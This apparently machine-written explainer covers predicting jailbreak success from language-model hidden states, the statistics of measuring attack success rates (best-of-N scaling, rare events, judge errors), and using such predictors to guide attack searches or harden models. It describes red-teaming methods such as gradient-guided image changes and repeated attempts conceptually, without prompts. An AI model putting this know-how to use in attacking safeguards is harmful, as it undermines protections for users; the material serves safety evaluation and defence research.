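# Predicting attack success from a model's hidden states, and optimising against the prediction

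## What is a predictor of attack success, and what is it used for?

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building a weapon, but some inputs still get a harmful reply. A predictor of attack success, or success predictor, is a small statistical model that estimates how likely a given input is to get a harmful reply. It uses the numbers that the language model computes while processing the input, so it can make the estimate before the model writes the first word of a reply. *Utilizing Jailbreak Probability to Attack and Safeguard Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trains such a predictor and uses it both to attack a model and to protect it. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) uses a related predictor to steer safety audits in which one model holds long test conversations with another.

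### From tokens to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, describe the usual sequence of steps. The model first assigns each token an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates for every token. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a small feed-forward network that processes each token position separately. The layer adds both to the vector it received:

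new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. MiniGPT-4, the open model on which Xu and colleagues trained their predictor, has 40 layers, and each hidden state has 5,120 numbers. A 50-token prompt therefore produces 2,000 hidden states. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden states can draw on the whole prompt.

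After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state of that last token into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token. It adds that token to the input and repeats the procedure until the model produces an end marker. Because the draw is usually random, the same input can get a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. Some researchers remove the randomness by always taking the top-scoring token. Anyone reporting an input's chance of success therefore has to name the sampling method as well as the model.

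### Safety training, jailbreaks and judges

During pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a very large body of text. It also picks up harmful knowledge, as He and colleagues note. Further training, called fine-tuning, then adapts the model to its job, and safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches it to refuse. The common method is reinforcement learning, in which people or other models rate replies and the training makes highly rated replies more likely.

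Newer variants include deliberative alignment, which Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) describe in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* It applies to models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. The model first learns from examples to recall and reason about a written safety policy, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for safe answers. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they train the model on known attacks paired with correct responses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers use adversarial training for almost all state-of-the-art models and increasingly combine safety-trained models with separate filters on inputs and outputs.

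Safety training mostly changes which replies are likely. The underlying knowledge can remain in the model, and an attacker can look for an input that brings it out. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a jailbreak as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", which includes failed attempts. A narrower meaning is more useful for work on prediction, which aims to distinguish the attempts that work from those that don't. Here, a jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give a harmful response it would otherwise refuse, and an input that only attempts this is an attack.

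A judge decides whether a response is harmful. It can be a person, but in large experiments it is nearly always another language model given written instructions. Xu and colleagues use a judge that labels each response safe or unsafe, while Jao and Lampinen use one that returns a score between 0 and 1.

Judges also differ in what they count as a success. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of standards. The loosest counts any reply that is not a refusal, even if its content is wrong. This catches failures of policy. The strictest requires the reply to be relevant, factually correct, in the right order where order matters, and complete enough to act on, so it measures how much real help an attacker gets. Neither standard is wrong, but they can give very different success counts for the same replies.

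### Probes and the access they need

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model. Each training example pairs a hidden state with a label for the property of interest, such as grammatical category or emotion (examples from He and colleagues). The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. Others, including the one Xu and colleagues built, are small neural networks.

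A probe's labels determine what it estimates. If they record whether a request is harmful, the probe gives a harm score for the request, but if they record whether the model gave a harmful reply, it predicts attack success. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) stress that harmful intent depends only on the prompt, whereas success also depends on the target model, the sampling method and the judge. For example, a blunt request for something dangerous is plainly harmful but may have almost no chance of success. Jao and Lampinen train on a third kind of label, which credits a turn in a conversation for high judge scores that come later. This is also a form of success prediction, but the output is a value for ranking conversations rather than the probability of one harmful reply.

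All of these probes require white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and hidden states as well as its replies. Security researchers often define white-box access more strictly. For Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, while a black-box attacker can do little more than send queries, and there are many "gray-box" cases in between. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) divides outside auditors' access to language models into finer levels. The first level is the text of the reply, the next adds the probabilities of words, and later levels add the hidden layers one after another, beginning with those nearest the output.

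Developers have white-box access to their own models, as does anyone who downloads a model with public weights, but customers of commercial chat services usually don't. This is probably a main reason most of the published evidence comes from small or older open models. Xu and colleagues trained on MiniGPT-4, Luo and colleagues mainly targeted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Jao and Lampinen mostly used Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. These results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems, which have different safety training and additional filters.

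### How a hidden state can carry information about a reply that does not exist yet

The basic reason is that the model computes the first token of its reply from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a chat model without a chain of thought can't deliberate before answering, because its first tokens already begin either a refusal or a compliant answer. Whatever determines which one it gives must therefore be present by the end of the prompt, and a probe at that position reads the same hidden state.

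What the hidden states reveal depends on the token position where they are read. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's instruction, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares hidden states before and after them. At the last token of the instruction, the hidden states group by whether the request is harmful, and at the last formatting token, they group by whether the model goes on to refuse. The later position is therefore a natural place to look for signs of attack success, although a judge considers more than whether the response opens with a refusal.

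The hidden state can also carry information about words further ahead. *Future Lens* (2023) found that a single hidden state reveals several subsequent tokens to some degree. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended this to entire replies, training probes at the end of the prompt to predict properties that the first token does not determine, such as the length of the reply or which animal will appear in a story. *LARFT* (2026) similarly probes for length at the first generated token, where nearly all the text is still to come, and at the last, where the model could simply have kept count.

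Dong and colleagues mention two mechanisms from earlier research, pre-caching and breadcrumbs, that might explain why a model trained to predict the next token would compute anything about later ones. Under pre-caching, training leads the model to compute some features early because attention at later positions will use them. Under breadcrumbs, the features that help with the current token happen to help with later tokens as well. A probe could also be detecting an instruction in the prompt. For example, a prompt that asks for a one-line answer makes a short reply likely, and a probe could pick up that instruction even if the model hasn't formed anything like a plan.

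A probe can extract information that the model may not use, so *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter test. An internal feature that encodes a later word counts as planning only if interfering with the feature also changes the text the model produces.

A probe can at best estimate the probability that an attack will succeed, because random sampling can produce both a refusal and a compliant reply from the same prompt and hidden state. The outcome is harder to predict for models with a chain of thought, since Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that the choice between refusing and complying can form at any point in the reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt may therefore read the hidden state before that choice has formed.

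### One request from input to verdict

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for pancake recipes, with pancakes standing in for some dangerous subject. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a user types "How do I make pancakes?" The software adds formatting tokens and splits the text into tokens, perhaps a dozen in all. The model turns each token into an embedding, which it updates layer by layer. At one of the later layers, a success predictor takes the last token's hidden state and returns 0.2, an estimate of the input's success probability. This is the chance that the judge will label one sampled response harmful. The estimate applies to this model, this sampling method and this judge.

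A tester checks the prediction by sampling ten replies. Seven are refusals, two contain a recipe that works, and one contains a recipe without any flour. A judge that counts everything except refusals finds three successes in ten. A judge that counts only correct and complete recipes finds two, which matches the prediction. But ten replies are too few to confirm it, because another ten could easily include no successes or four.

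If the user rewords the question, the hidden states change and the predictor may return 0.6, even though the user still wants pancakes. If the developer retrains the model, the original wording may have a different chance of success, and the predictor may need retraining too.

### Three uses of the prediction

The first use is measuring risk without generating replies. In the pancake example, the tester had to sample ten replies and have a judge assess each one to check a single input. The predictor needs only one pass of the prompt through the model and a very small calculation. Developers could use it to rank a large pool of test inputs, then run the judge only on those with the highest predicted risk. They could also place a filter in front of the model that blocks any input whose score exceeds a threshold, which is the setting Luo and colleagues study. The predictor saves work only after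 it has been trained on replies that a judge has already labelled.

Testers can also use a success predictor to guide a search for weaknesses, choosing or changing inputs so that the predictor's output rises. Guided search is a form of red teaming, which Vassilev and colleagues define as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system. Jao and Lampinen use an auditor model to propose several next messages in a conversation. The target model answers each one, the probe scores the resulting branches, and the search continues only from the most promising. The target has already given some replies by then, so the prediction is about what the conversation may lead to. Xu and colleagues instead change a picture that accompanies a written question. They can calculate how a small change to the picture would affect the prediction, because the path from picture to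 hidden state to predicted probability is one continuous computation.

The third use is as a training signal. Xu and colleagues keep the predictor fixed and adjust the language model's weights to lower the predicted probability of success on attack inputs. They also describe a variant that instead adds protective noise to incoming pictures. Both are forms of hardening, which means changing a model or its inputs so that fewer attacks succeed.

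Guided search changes the input to raise the predicted probability of attack success towards 1, while training changes the model to lower the same probability towards 0.

Search and training require more of the predictor than measuring risk does. For measuring risk, high predictions and harmful replies only need to tend to occur together on the inputs in question. For search and training, the true chance of success must also change when the prediction changes. A probe may rely on a feature that accompanied success in its training data without contributing to it. An attacker or a developer can then shift the prediction a long way without changing the replies.

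## How is an input's chance of success measured?

A tester can check a success predictor only against a separate measurement of the chance it is meant to predict. The direct method is to send the same input many times and count the harmful replies. Success probability, written p, is the share of harmful replies that the count would settle on if the sampling never stopped. Testers have to stop somewhere, so they use the share among n replies:

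estimate of p = harmful replies / n

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs*, another version of their MiniGPT-4 work described above, note that this estimate is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions it averages out at p. They also give its variance, the average squared distance between the estimate and p:

variance = p(1 − p) / n

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives a typical size for the error. For the ten replies to the pancake request, with a true success probability of 0.2, it is about 0.13. Halving it takes four times as many replies. For a given number of replies, the standard deviation is largest at p = 0.5, where a tester would need 2,500 replies to bring it down to one percentage point.

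### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Many studies record only whether an attack worked. When replies are random, that label depends on chance as well as on the input. Suppose two inputs have success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and a tester samples one reply to each. The labels rank the inputs correctly 49% of the time and wrongly 9% of the time. In the other 42%, both inputs get the same label.

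Counting an input as a success if any of 40 replies is harmful loses information in a different way. An input with a 0.1 probability of getting a harmful reply on each try has about a 98.5% chance of getting at least one in 40, so it usually receives the same label as an input that gets a harmful reply every time.

Xu and colleagues found wide variation in success rates that such labels don't record. They sampled 40 replies from MiniGPT-4 to each request drawn from three public collections of harmful requests, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Some requests succeeded 0 times and others all 40 times, with many counts in between. Chance can't explain that range, because if every request had a success probability of 0.5, nearly all the counts would fall between 10 and 30.

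They then picked one request and made ten estimates of its success probability from 5 replies each, ten from 20 and ten from 40. The last column below is calculated from the formula, using each row's mean as p. Variances are in squared percentage points.

| Replies per estimate | Lowest and highest estimate | Mean | Reported variance | Variance from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% and 80% | 54.0% | 404 | 497 |
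| 20 | 30% and 60% | 44.0% | 99 | 123 |
| 40 | 37.5% and 60% | 50.3% | 64.3 | 62.5 |

The agreement is about as good as ten repetitions allow, since a variance computed from ten values can easily be off by a third. The typical error, measured as a standard deviation, falls from 20 points to 10 and then to 8. With five replies, the same request could look completely safe or highly vulnerable, and this noise also enters the labels a predictor trains on.

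### Rare successes

Forty replies are too few to estimate p for an input that rarely succeeds. If p is 0.0001, or one harmful reply in 10,000, then 40 replies contain no success 99.6% of the time. The estimate is then 0, and the variance formula also gives 0, which wrongly suggests that the estimate is certain.

An input that never succeeds in testing may still have some chance of success, and an upper confidence bound estimates how large that chance could be. For test conditions without a single success, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact 95% upper bound of 3.6%, which corresponds to no successes in 100 independent trials. For no successes in 40 trials, the same calculation gives 8.8%. Eleven of the requests that Xu and colleagues tested never succeeded in 40 replies, but any one of them could still have a success probability of several per cent.

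The problem also affects success rates across a set of requests. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) sent plain harmful requests to 33 open models and took one non-random reply to each. Most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, so a small set could easily give a robust model a measured rate of exactly zero. With 50 or more requests, the rates predicted well how the models would rank against a collection of attacks that needs much more compute, though safer models would need more requests.

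Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often checking only one reply per request misses a harmful one. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak wording, to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always output its top-scoring token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one reply that the judge called harmful. The same change raised the figure for Phi-4 from 1.0% to 27.1%, and for Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%.

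Ten thousand replies per request is too expensive for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They sample from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful replies more often, then weight each harmful reply to undo the alteration:

weight = probability of the reply under the original model / probability under the altered copy

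The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of replies, including harmless ones. If half of the altered copy's replies are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less probable under the original model, then each harmful reply counts as 0.0002 and the estimate is 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001. The method estimated probabilities of around 0.0001 with 500 replies, and it generally matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It needs white-box access, and a poorly chosen copy makes the weights vary so much that the estimate becomes unreliable.

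*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for estimating probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.000000001. The method splits a rare event into more common steps, each reaching a higher level of some score, and multiplies the chances of getting from one level to the next. For example, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion. The published estimates include tests on a single-layer model, which is much simpler than a chat assistant.

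Even an accurate estimate applies only to the exact wording tested. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to get around refusals. For one request, the estimated success probability on Llama-3.1-8B was about 0.0000001 with the original wording and 0.28 with the most harmful rewording, so a tester who measured only the original would have called the request safe.

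Estimates for many wordings are more useful than one precise number. If F is the share of test inputs whose success probability is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new inputs exceeds the threshold is 1 − F^n. Angell and colleagues computed F from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% reasonably well. This works only if the new inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, and an attacker has no reason to stick to that source.

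### Repeated attempts

An attacker needs only one success. If every try is independent and succeeds with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in N tries = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If an input succeeds with probability p = 0.01 on each try, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 100 tries and more than 99% in 500. At p = 0.0001, it takes 10,000 tries to reach a 63% chance.

Applying this formula to the average success rate of a set of requests gives the wrong answer, because requests differ in how often they succeed. Suppose half of the requests succeed on 2% of tries and the other half never do. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts that 63% of requests will succeed within 100 tries. The true figure is 43%, because the second half will not succeed however many tries are made.

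Using a separate observed rate for each request can instead underestimate its chance of success. A request that succeeds on 0.5% of tries has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The tester would then record a rate of 0 and predict that the request will never succeed, even though it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with both problems by modelling how success rates vary between requests. In their set-up, each try can use a new version of the attack as well as a new reply, so the rate belongs to a request under an attack method rather than to one fixed input. They assume that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They fit both numbers to the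 raw counts, which allows for the possibility that a request with no successes in 100 tries has a small positive rate. When N is large, the share of requests that have still not succeeded follows a simple rule:

share left after N tries = share left after n tries × (n / N)^α

With invented numbers, if 40% of requests are left after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16% will be left after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the rule on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the method that plugs in each request's observed rate. They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken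 it by the 15th.

A later paper, *Depth, Not Breadth*, disputes the shape of the curve. It finds that some requests succeed on nearly every try and many others rarely or never do, a pattern that a single Beta distribution can't represent. The paper adds a separate group of requests with a success rate of exactly zero, which fits the data better. However, 100 failed attempts can't distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of one in 10,000, and the two lead to very different predictions for an attacker who can make many attempts.

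The attack in *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) makes many randomly altered versions of each request, and some versions are more likely to succeed than others. The chance of at least one success therefore depends on whether the replies all come from one version or from different versions. If half the versions succeed 20% of the time and half never do, two replies to one randomly chosen version succeed at least once 18% of the time, while single replies to two randomly chosen versions do so 19% of the time. The gap grows with the number of replies.

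Biroli's model also replaces the fixed exponent α with one that rises slowly as N grows. It was fitted on up to 100 altered versions per request and tested on up to 10,000. It predicted the share of requests left to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, while the Beta method was off by a factor of 1.6 on one and 1.9 on the other.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives from a theoretical model that the share of requests still failing shrinks as a power of N under weak attacks, as in the rule above, and exponentially, which is much faster, under strong attacks. Biroli argues that the size of the test set can also cause a switch to exponential decline. Once every other request has almost certainly succeeded, the curve follows the hardest request, whose chance of still failing always declines exponentially. A larger test set would postpone the switch, so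 a measured curve may depend as much on the set of requests as on the model.

### How judge errors distort small rates

All of these estimates count a judge's verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. A judge's false-positive rate is the share of unsuccessful replies that it labels as successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The best judge had false-positive rates of 5.8% on one set and 3.9% on the other.

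An error rate of 3.9% is tolerable only when successes are common. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 replies if the judge had that false-positive rate and never missed a real success.

| True success probability | Real successes | False positives | Measured rate | Share of flagged replies that are real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 195 | 52.0% | 96% |
| 1% | 100 | 386 | 4.9% | 21% |
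| 0.1% | 10 | 390 | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 390 | 3.9% | 0.3% |

In the last two rows, the true rates differ by a factor of ten, but the measured rates are almost the same. More sampling doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the judge's error.

The 3.9% is probably too pessimistic for inputs that mostly get flat refusals, because Mu measured it on replies that were not refusals, which are harder to judge. But even a very small error rate matters when a single flagged reply counts as success. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would find at least one "success" for 63% of requests after 10,000 replies each, even if the model never gave a harmful reply. Such errors could account for some of the 74.0% that Angell and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B. Their 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that their judge usually wrongly flags fewer than one reply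 in 10,000, at least on that model's replies, but without human checks of the flagged replies, it is hard to tell how much of the 74.0% reflects harmful replies.

Biroli had two automatic judges label the same 12 million replies from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The first flagged 4.4% as harmful and the second flagged 0.3%. In a blind human audit of 500 replies from another run of the same attack, 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 replies flagged only by the first judge were harmful, so the success rate it measured on those requests was almost entirely due to its errors.

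Of the harmful replies that at least one judge flagged, the stricter judge caught 30% and the lenient judge caught 85%. The audit also found harmful content in 3 of 96 replies that neither judge had flagged. Those 96 represent about 3.8 million replies, so the harmful replies that both judges missed may outnumber the ones they caught.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled a larger set of 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had called harmful, taken from several attacks on four open models. They found 1,437 harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%), though the paper prints these percentages the wrong way round. The labellers counted partial compliance and instructions that wouldn't work as harmful, so most of the judge's errors were replies that didn't comply even by this lenient standard.

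*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four other judges on these replies, and on average they did only slightly better than guessing. In Mu's results, the best judge agreed with people on more than 92% of replies in both sets. At least part of the difference is due to how the replies were selected, because one judge had already mislabelled every harmless reply in *A Coin Flip for Safety* as harmful, whereas Mu's sets also contained easier cases.

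*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes from experiments with small models that the choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Checking only for stock refusal phrases is especially unreliable. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* found that this method gave higher success rates than a model judge on replies from four commercial models. In Mu's comparison, judges that split the decision into smaller questions did better. Beyer and colleagues required two judges to agree, and in Biroli's audit 88% of the replies flagged by both judges were harmful. However, both judges flagged only 0.12% of the 12 million replies, so this rule reduces false positives but misses many real successes.

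*A Coin Flip for Safety* also proposes correcting the reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirm. If the reported rate is 60% and people confirm a quarter of the flags, the corrected rate is 15%. This doesn't account for successes that the judge missed. Precision also changes with the attack, the target model, the type of request and, as the table shows, the success probability itself, so testers have to measure it again on flagged replies from each new experiment.

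## How is a network trained to predict that chance from hidden states?

A tester who has measured the success probability of many inputs can train a probe to estimate it for new ones. The tester collects inputs, samples and judges replies, records hidden states, chooses which ones the probe will read, fits the probe, and tests it on requests not in the training data.

### Collecting inputs, labels and hidden states

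The inputs need to differ in how often they succeed. If nearly all of them fail, a predictor can do well by returning a number close to 0 every time. Xu and colleagues used harmful requests from three public collections, AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. They trained on 80% of these and tested on the other 20%. Because MiniGPT-4 takes a picture along with the text, they paired every request with the same photo of a panda. The set contains no harmless requests, so the results don't show what the predictor would return for an ordinary question.

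Related inputs have to go in the same set, either training or test. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained probes to flag harmful replies and split their data by prompt, so that all replies to a prompt were in the same set. Rewordings of a request also have to stay together, because a probe trained on one wording can score well on another just by recognising the request.

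For each input, the tester samples n replies and uses the share judged harmful as the label. The hidden states are the same for all n replies, so computing them takes only one pass through the model per input. Nearly all the compute therefore goes to generating and judging replies.

A tester who can sample 4,000 replies can label 800 inputs with 5 replies each or 100 inputs with 40 each. Five-reply labels are noisy, but they are too high about as often as too low, so the errors tend to cancel out over a large training set. If the training set is small, the network can memorise the errors instead. Test labels need more replies per input, because any noise in them looks like a mistake by the predictor.

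### Choosing a layer and a token position

A 40-layer model produces 40 hidden states for every token. Many probes use only the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which can contain information from all the tokens before it. Others use pooling, which combines the hidden states of several tokens, for example by averaging them. To choose a layer, a tester can train one probe per layer and compare them on a validation set, which is separate from both the training and the test data. Picking the best of 40 layers on the test set would overstate how well the probe works on new requests, because the highest score is usually partly due to chance.

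In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of several models to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. In Qwen3-4B, the probe barely worked on the embeddings but worked well after the first layer. An embedding depends only on its own token, so the last token's embedding contains no information about the rest of the prompt. The harmful training prompts were captions of sexually explicit images, and the benign ones were descriptions of happy home life. A few words are probably enough to tell these apart, which would explain why the probe worked after only one layer.

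Xu and colleagues predicted success more accurately from later layers, which they attribute to those layers being closer to the model's output. The two results come from different models and data, but they are consistent if a prompt's topic is easy to read from early layers and the model's response takes more layers to form.

### Fitting the probe

The simplest readout is a logistic probe. It multiplies the hidden state h by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a number q between 0 and 1:

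z = w · h + b

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts w and b to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. For yes-or-no labels, the usual choice is cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

Here y is 1 if the reply was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. For a harmful reply, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. If the tester has k harmful replies out of n for the same input, the losses add up to

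loss = −[k log q + (n − k) log(1 − q)]

This total is lowest when q equals k/n, and inputs with more replies automatically count for more.

A logistic probe can only add up separate contributions from each number in the hidden state. A small multilayer network can also represent combinations, such as a feature that matters only when another is present. A typical three-layer version is

a₁ = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

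a₂ = ReLU(W₂a₁ + b₂)

q = sigmoid(W₃a₂ + b₃)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and sigmoid is the conversion the logistic probe uses. The extra weights make the network more flexible, but also better at memorising a small training set.

When the label is already an estimated probability, as it is for Xu and colleagues, squared error is a natural loss:

loss = (q − estimate of p)²

Liu and colleagues trained two-layer networks with cross-entropy because their labels only record whether a prompt is harmful. The choice of loss doesn't depend on the size of the network.

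With enough data, both losses lead to the true probability, but squared error never falls to zero on noisy labels. On average it equals

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

The added term is the label's variance, which no predictor can remove. At p = 0.5, it is 0.05 with 5 replies and about 0.006 with 40, so a tester can't fairly compare squared errors between labels based on different numbers of replies.

Squared error and cross-entropy also treat small probabilities differently. Suppose an input has a success probability of 0.1 and the probe predicts 0.001. The squared error is about 0.01, the same as when the probe predicts 0.401 and the true probability is 0.5. Cross-entropy rises 0.37 above its minimum in the first case and only 0.02 in the second. Cross-entropy is therefore the better choice when a tester needs to tell rare successes from very rare ones.

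### The Jailbreak Probability Prediction Network

Xu and colleagues call their predictor the Jailbreak Probability Prediction Network. It consists of 40 networks, one for each layer of MiniGPT-4. Each network has three layers and takes 5,120 numbers as input, the size of one hidden state. It is unclear from the paper whether those numbers come from the last token or from an average over tokens. The networks train separately, so every input gets 40 predictions.

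To see how the number of replies affects the result, Xu and colleagues trained three versions, with labels based on 5, 20 and 40 replies per request. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.2 of the estimated success probability:

accuracy = share of test requests with |q − estimate of p| ≤ 0.2

With 20 or 40 replies, accuracy stayed above 80% in every layer after the 20th, and with 40 it exceeded 90% in some of those layers. With 5 replies, it stayed below 70%.

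MiniGPT-4 has to generate the replies for every label and GPT-4 has to judge them, so basing each label on 40 replies instead of 20 doubles the number of replies and verdicts needed. A harm score takes much less compute to train because it doesn't require generating replies. Liu and colleagues needed about 19 minutes on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, to extract hidden states and train their classifier for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a far larger model than MiniGPT-4.

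Xu and colleagues report the accuracy of the predictions only with the panda photo, so the figures may not hold for other photos. When they replaced it with random photos, the average success rate of the test requests barely changed, from 51.5% to 51.1%, which suggests that an unrelated photo has little influence on the replies.

MiniGPT-4 is also an old model, from 2023, and weakly protected. More than half of its replies to these requests were harmful without any attack. Most of the open models that Beyer and colleagues tested rarely complied with plain harmful requests, so a predictor for one of them would have far fewer successes to learn from.

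### What the accuracy figure leaves out

An accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how a constant guess would score. If the success probabilities of the test requests were spread evenly between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 would be within 0.2 of the true value for 40% of them. If three quarters of the requests had values of 0.6 or more, guessing 0.8 would score 75%. The later layers are probably more accurate than any constant guess on MiniGPT-4, because its success counts vary widely, but Xu and colleagues don't report that comparison. On a model that complied with fewer than 5% of requests and never gave a harmful reply to the rest, guessing 0 would score at least 95%.

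Accuracy can be misleading, as one result from Liu and colleagues shows. Their classifier for Qwen3-4B was right 84.4% of the time on a public set of toxic and neutral texts. But its reported precision and recall imply that about 84% of the texts were toxic and that it flagged almost every text, so always answering "toxic" would have done just as well. Its AUROC was only 0.60, where random guessing gives 0.5.

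Xu and colleagues don't state how many replies each test label is based on, which makes their figures harder to interpret because the labels are noisy. Suppose a request has a success probability of exactly 0.5 and a perfect predictor returns 0.5. A label estimated from 5 replies will be within 0.2 of that prediction only if two or three of the replies are harmful, which happens 62.5% of the time. With 20 replies, the label will be that close about 96% of the time, and with 40, about 99%.

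The gap between 5 and 20 replies would reflect what the networks had learned if all three versions were tested on the same labels. But if each was tested on labels based on the same number of replies as its training labels, much of the gap could come from noise in the test labels rather than a worse predictor.

The tolerance of 0.2 is also too wide for low probabilities. A prediction of 0.19 counts as correct for a request that never succeeds, even though it implies an 88% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries.

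A calibration test would reveal errors of this kind. The tester sorts the test requests into groups with similar predictions and compares each group's average prediction with its average measured success rate:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of requests in the group × |average prediction − average measured rate|)

A predictor that was 0.15 too high on every request would get 100% accuracy within 0.2, but its calibration error would be 0.15. Averaging over a group also removes much of the noise in individual labels.

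The predictor should also be tested on ranking, because a constant guess equal to the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one request from another. A ranking test checks how often the predictor gives the higher number to the request with the higher measured rate. For yes-or-no outcomes, AUROC measures this, and a constant guess scores 0.5. Good ranking is the main requirement for deciding which inputs to send to an expensive judge, but estimating how many attacks will succeed requires good calibration.

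### Reading one layer, several layers or a whole conversation

Research from 2025 and 2026 compares other ways of reading hidden states, but mostly for related tasks rather than for predicting an attack's success before the model replies. Guan and colleagues compared four ways of reading the 48th layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained probes on the prompt and reply together, using 20,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe. Their main test used 829 replies the model wrote under two jailbreak attacks. They also checked the replies piece by piece, as if the model were still writing them.

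In the table, hₜ is the hidden state at token t, T is the number of tokens, and w and b are learned. "False alarms" is the share of safe replies that triggered at least one alarm during the piece-by-piece check.

| Readout | Score | AUROC on full replies | Harmful replies caught piece by piece | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | w · (average of all hₜ) + b | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Last token | w · h_T + b | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% |
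| Rolling | highest average of (w · hₜ + b) over any 16 tokens in a row | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention | weighted sum of per-token scores, with learned weights, + b | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% |

On full replies, the four readouts were almost equally good at ranking harmful cases above safe ones. The differences were larger on partial replies, where the last-token readout missed more than a third of the harmful ones. This may be because the last token of an unfinished reply can fall in the middle of an innocuous phrase. The rolling readout can pick up a short harmful passage that an average over the whole text would dilute.

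The same experiment shows why good ranking doesn't guarantee a reliable threshold. Guan and colleagues set thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe replies, using a calibration set with only 51 safe replies. On the test set, the mean readout flagged 19.0% of safe replies and the rolling readout flagged 12.2%, even though the mean readout had the highest AUROC of the four.

They also compared the probes with Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model with 4 billion parameters. It reached an AUROC of 0.996 from the text alone, slightly better than any of the probes. The advantage of using hidden states in this experiment was that it took less computation. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe, which reuses hidden states that the main model has already computed.

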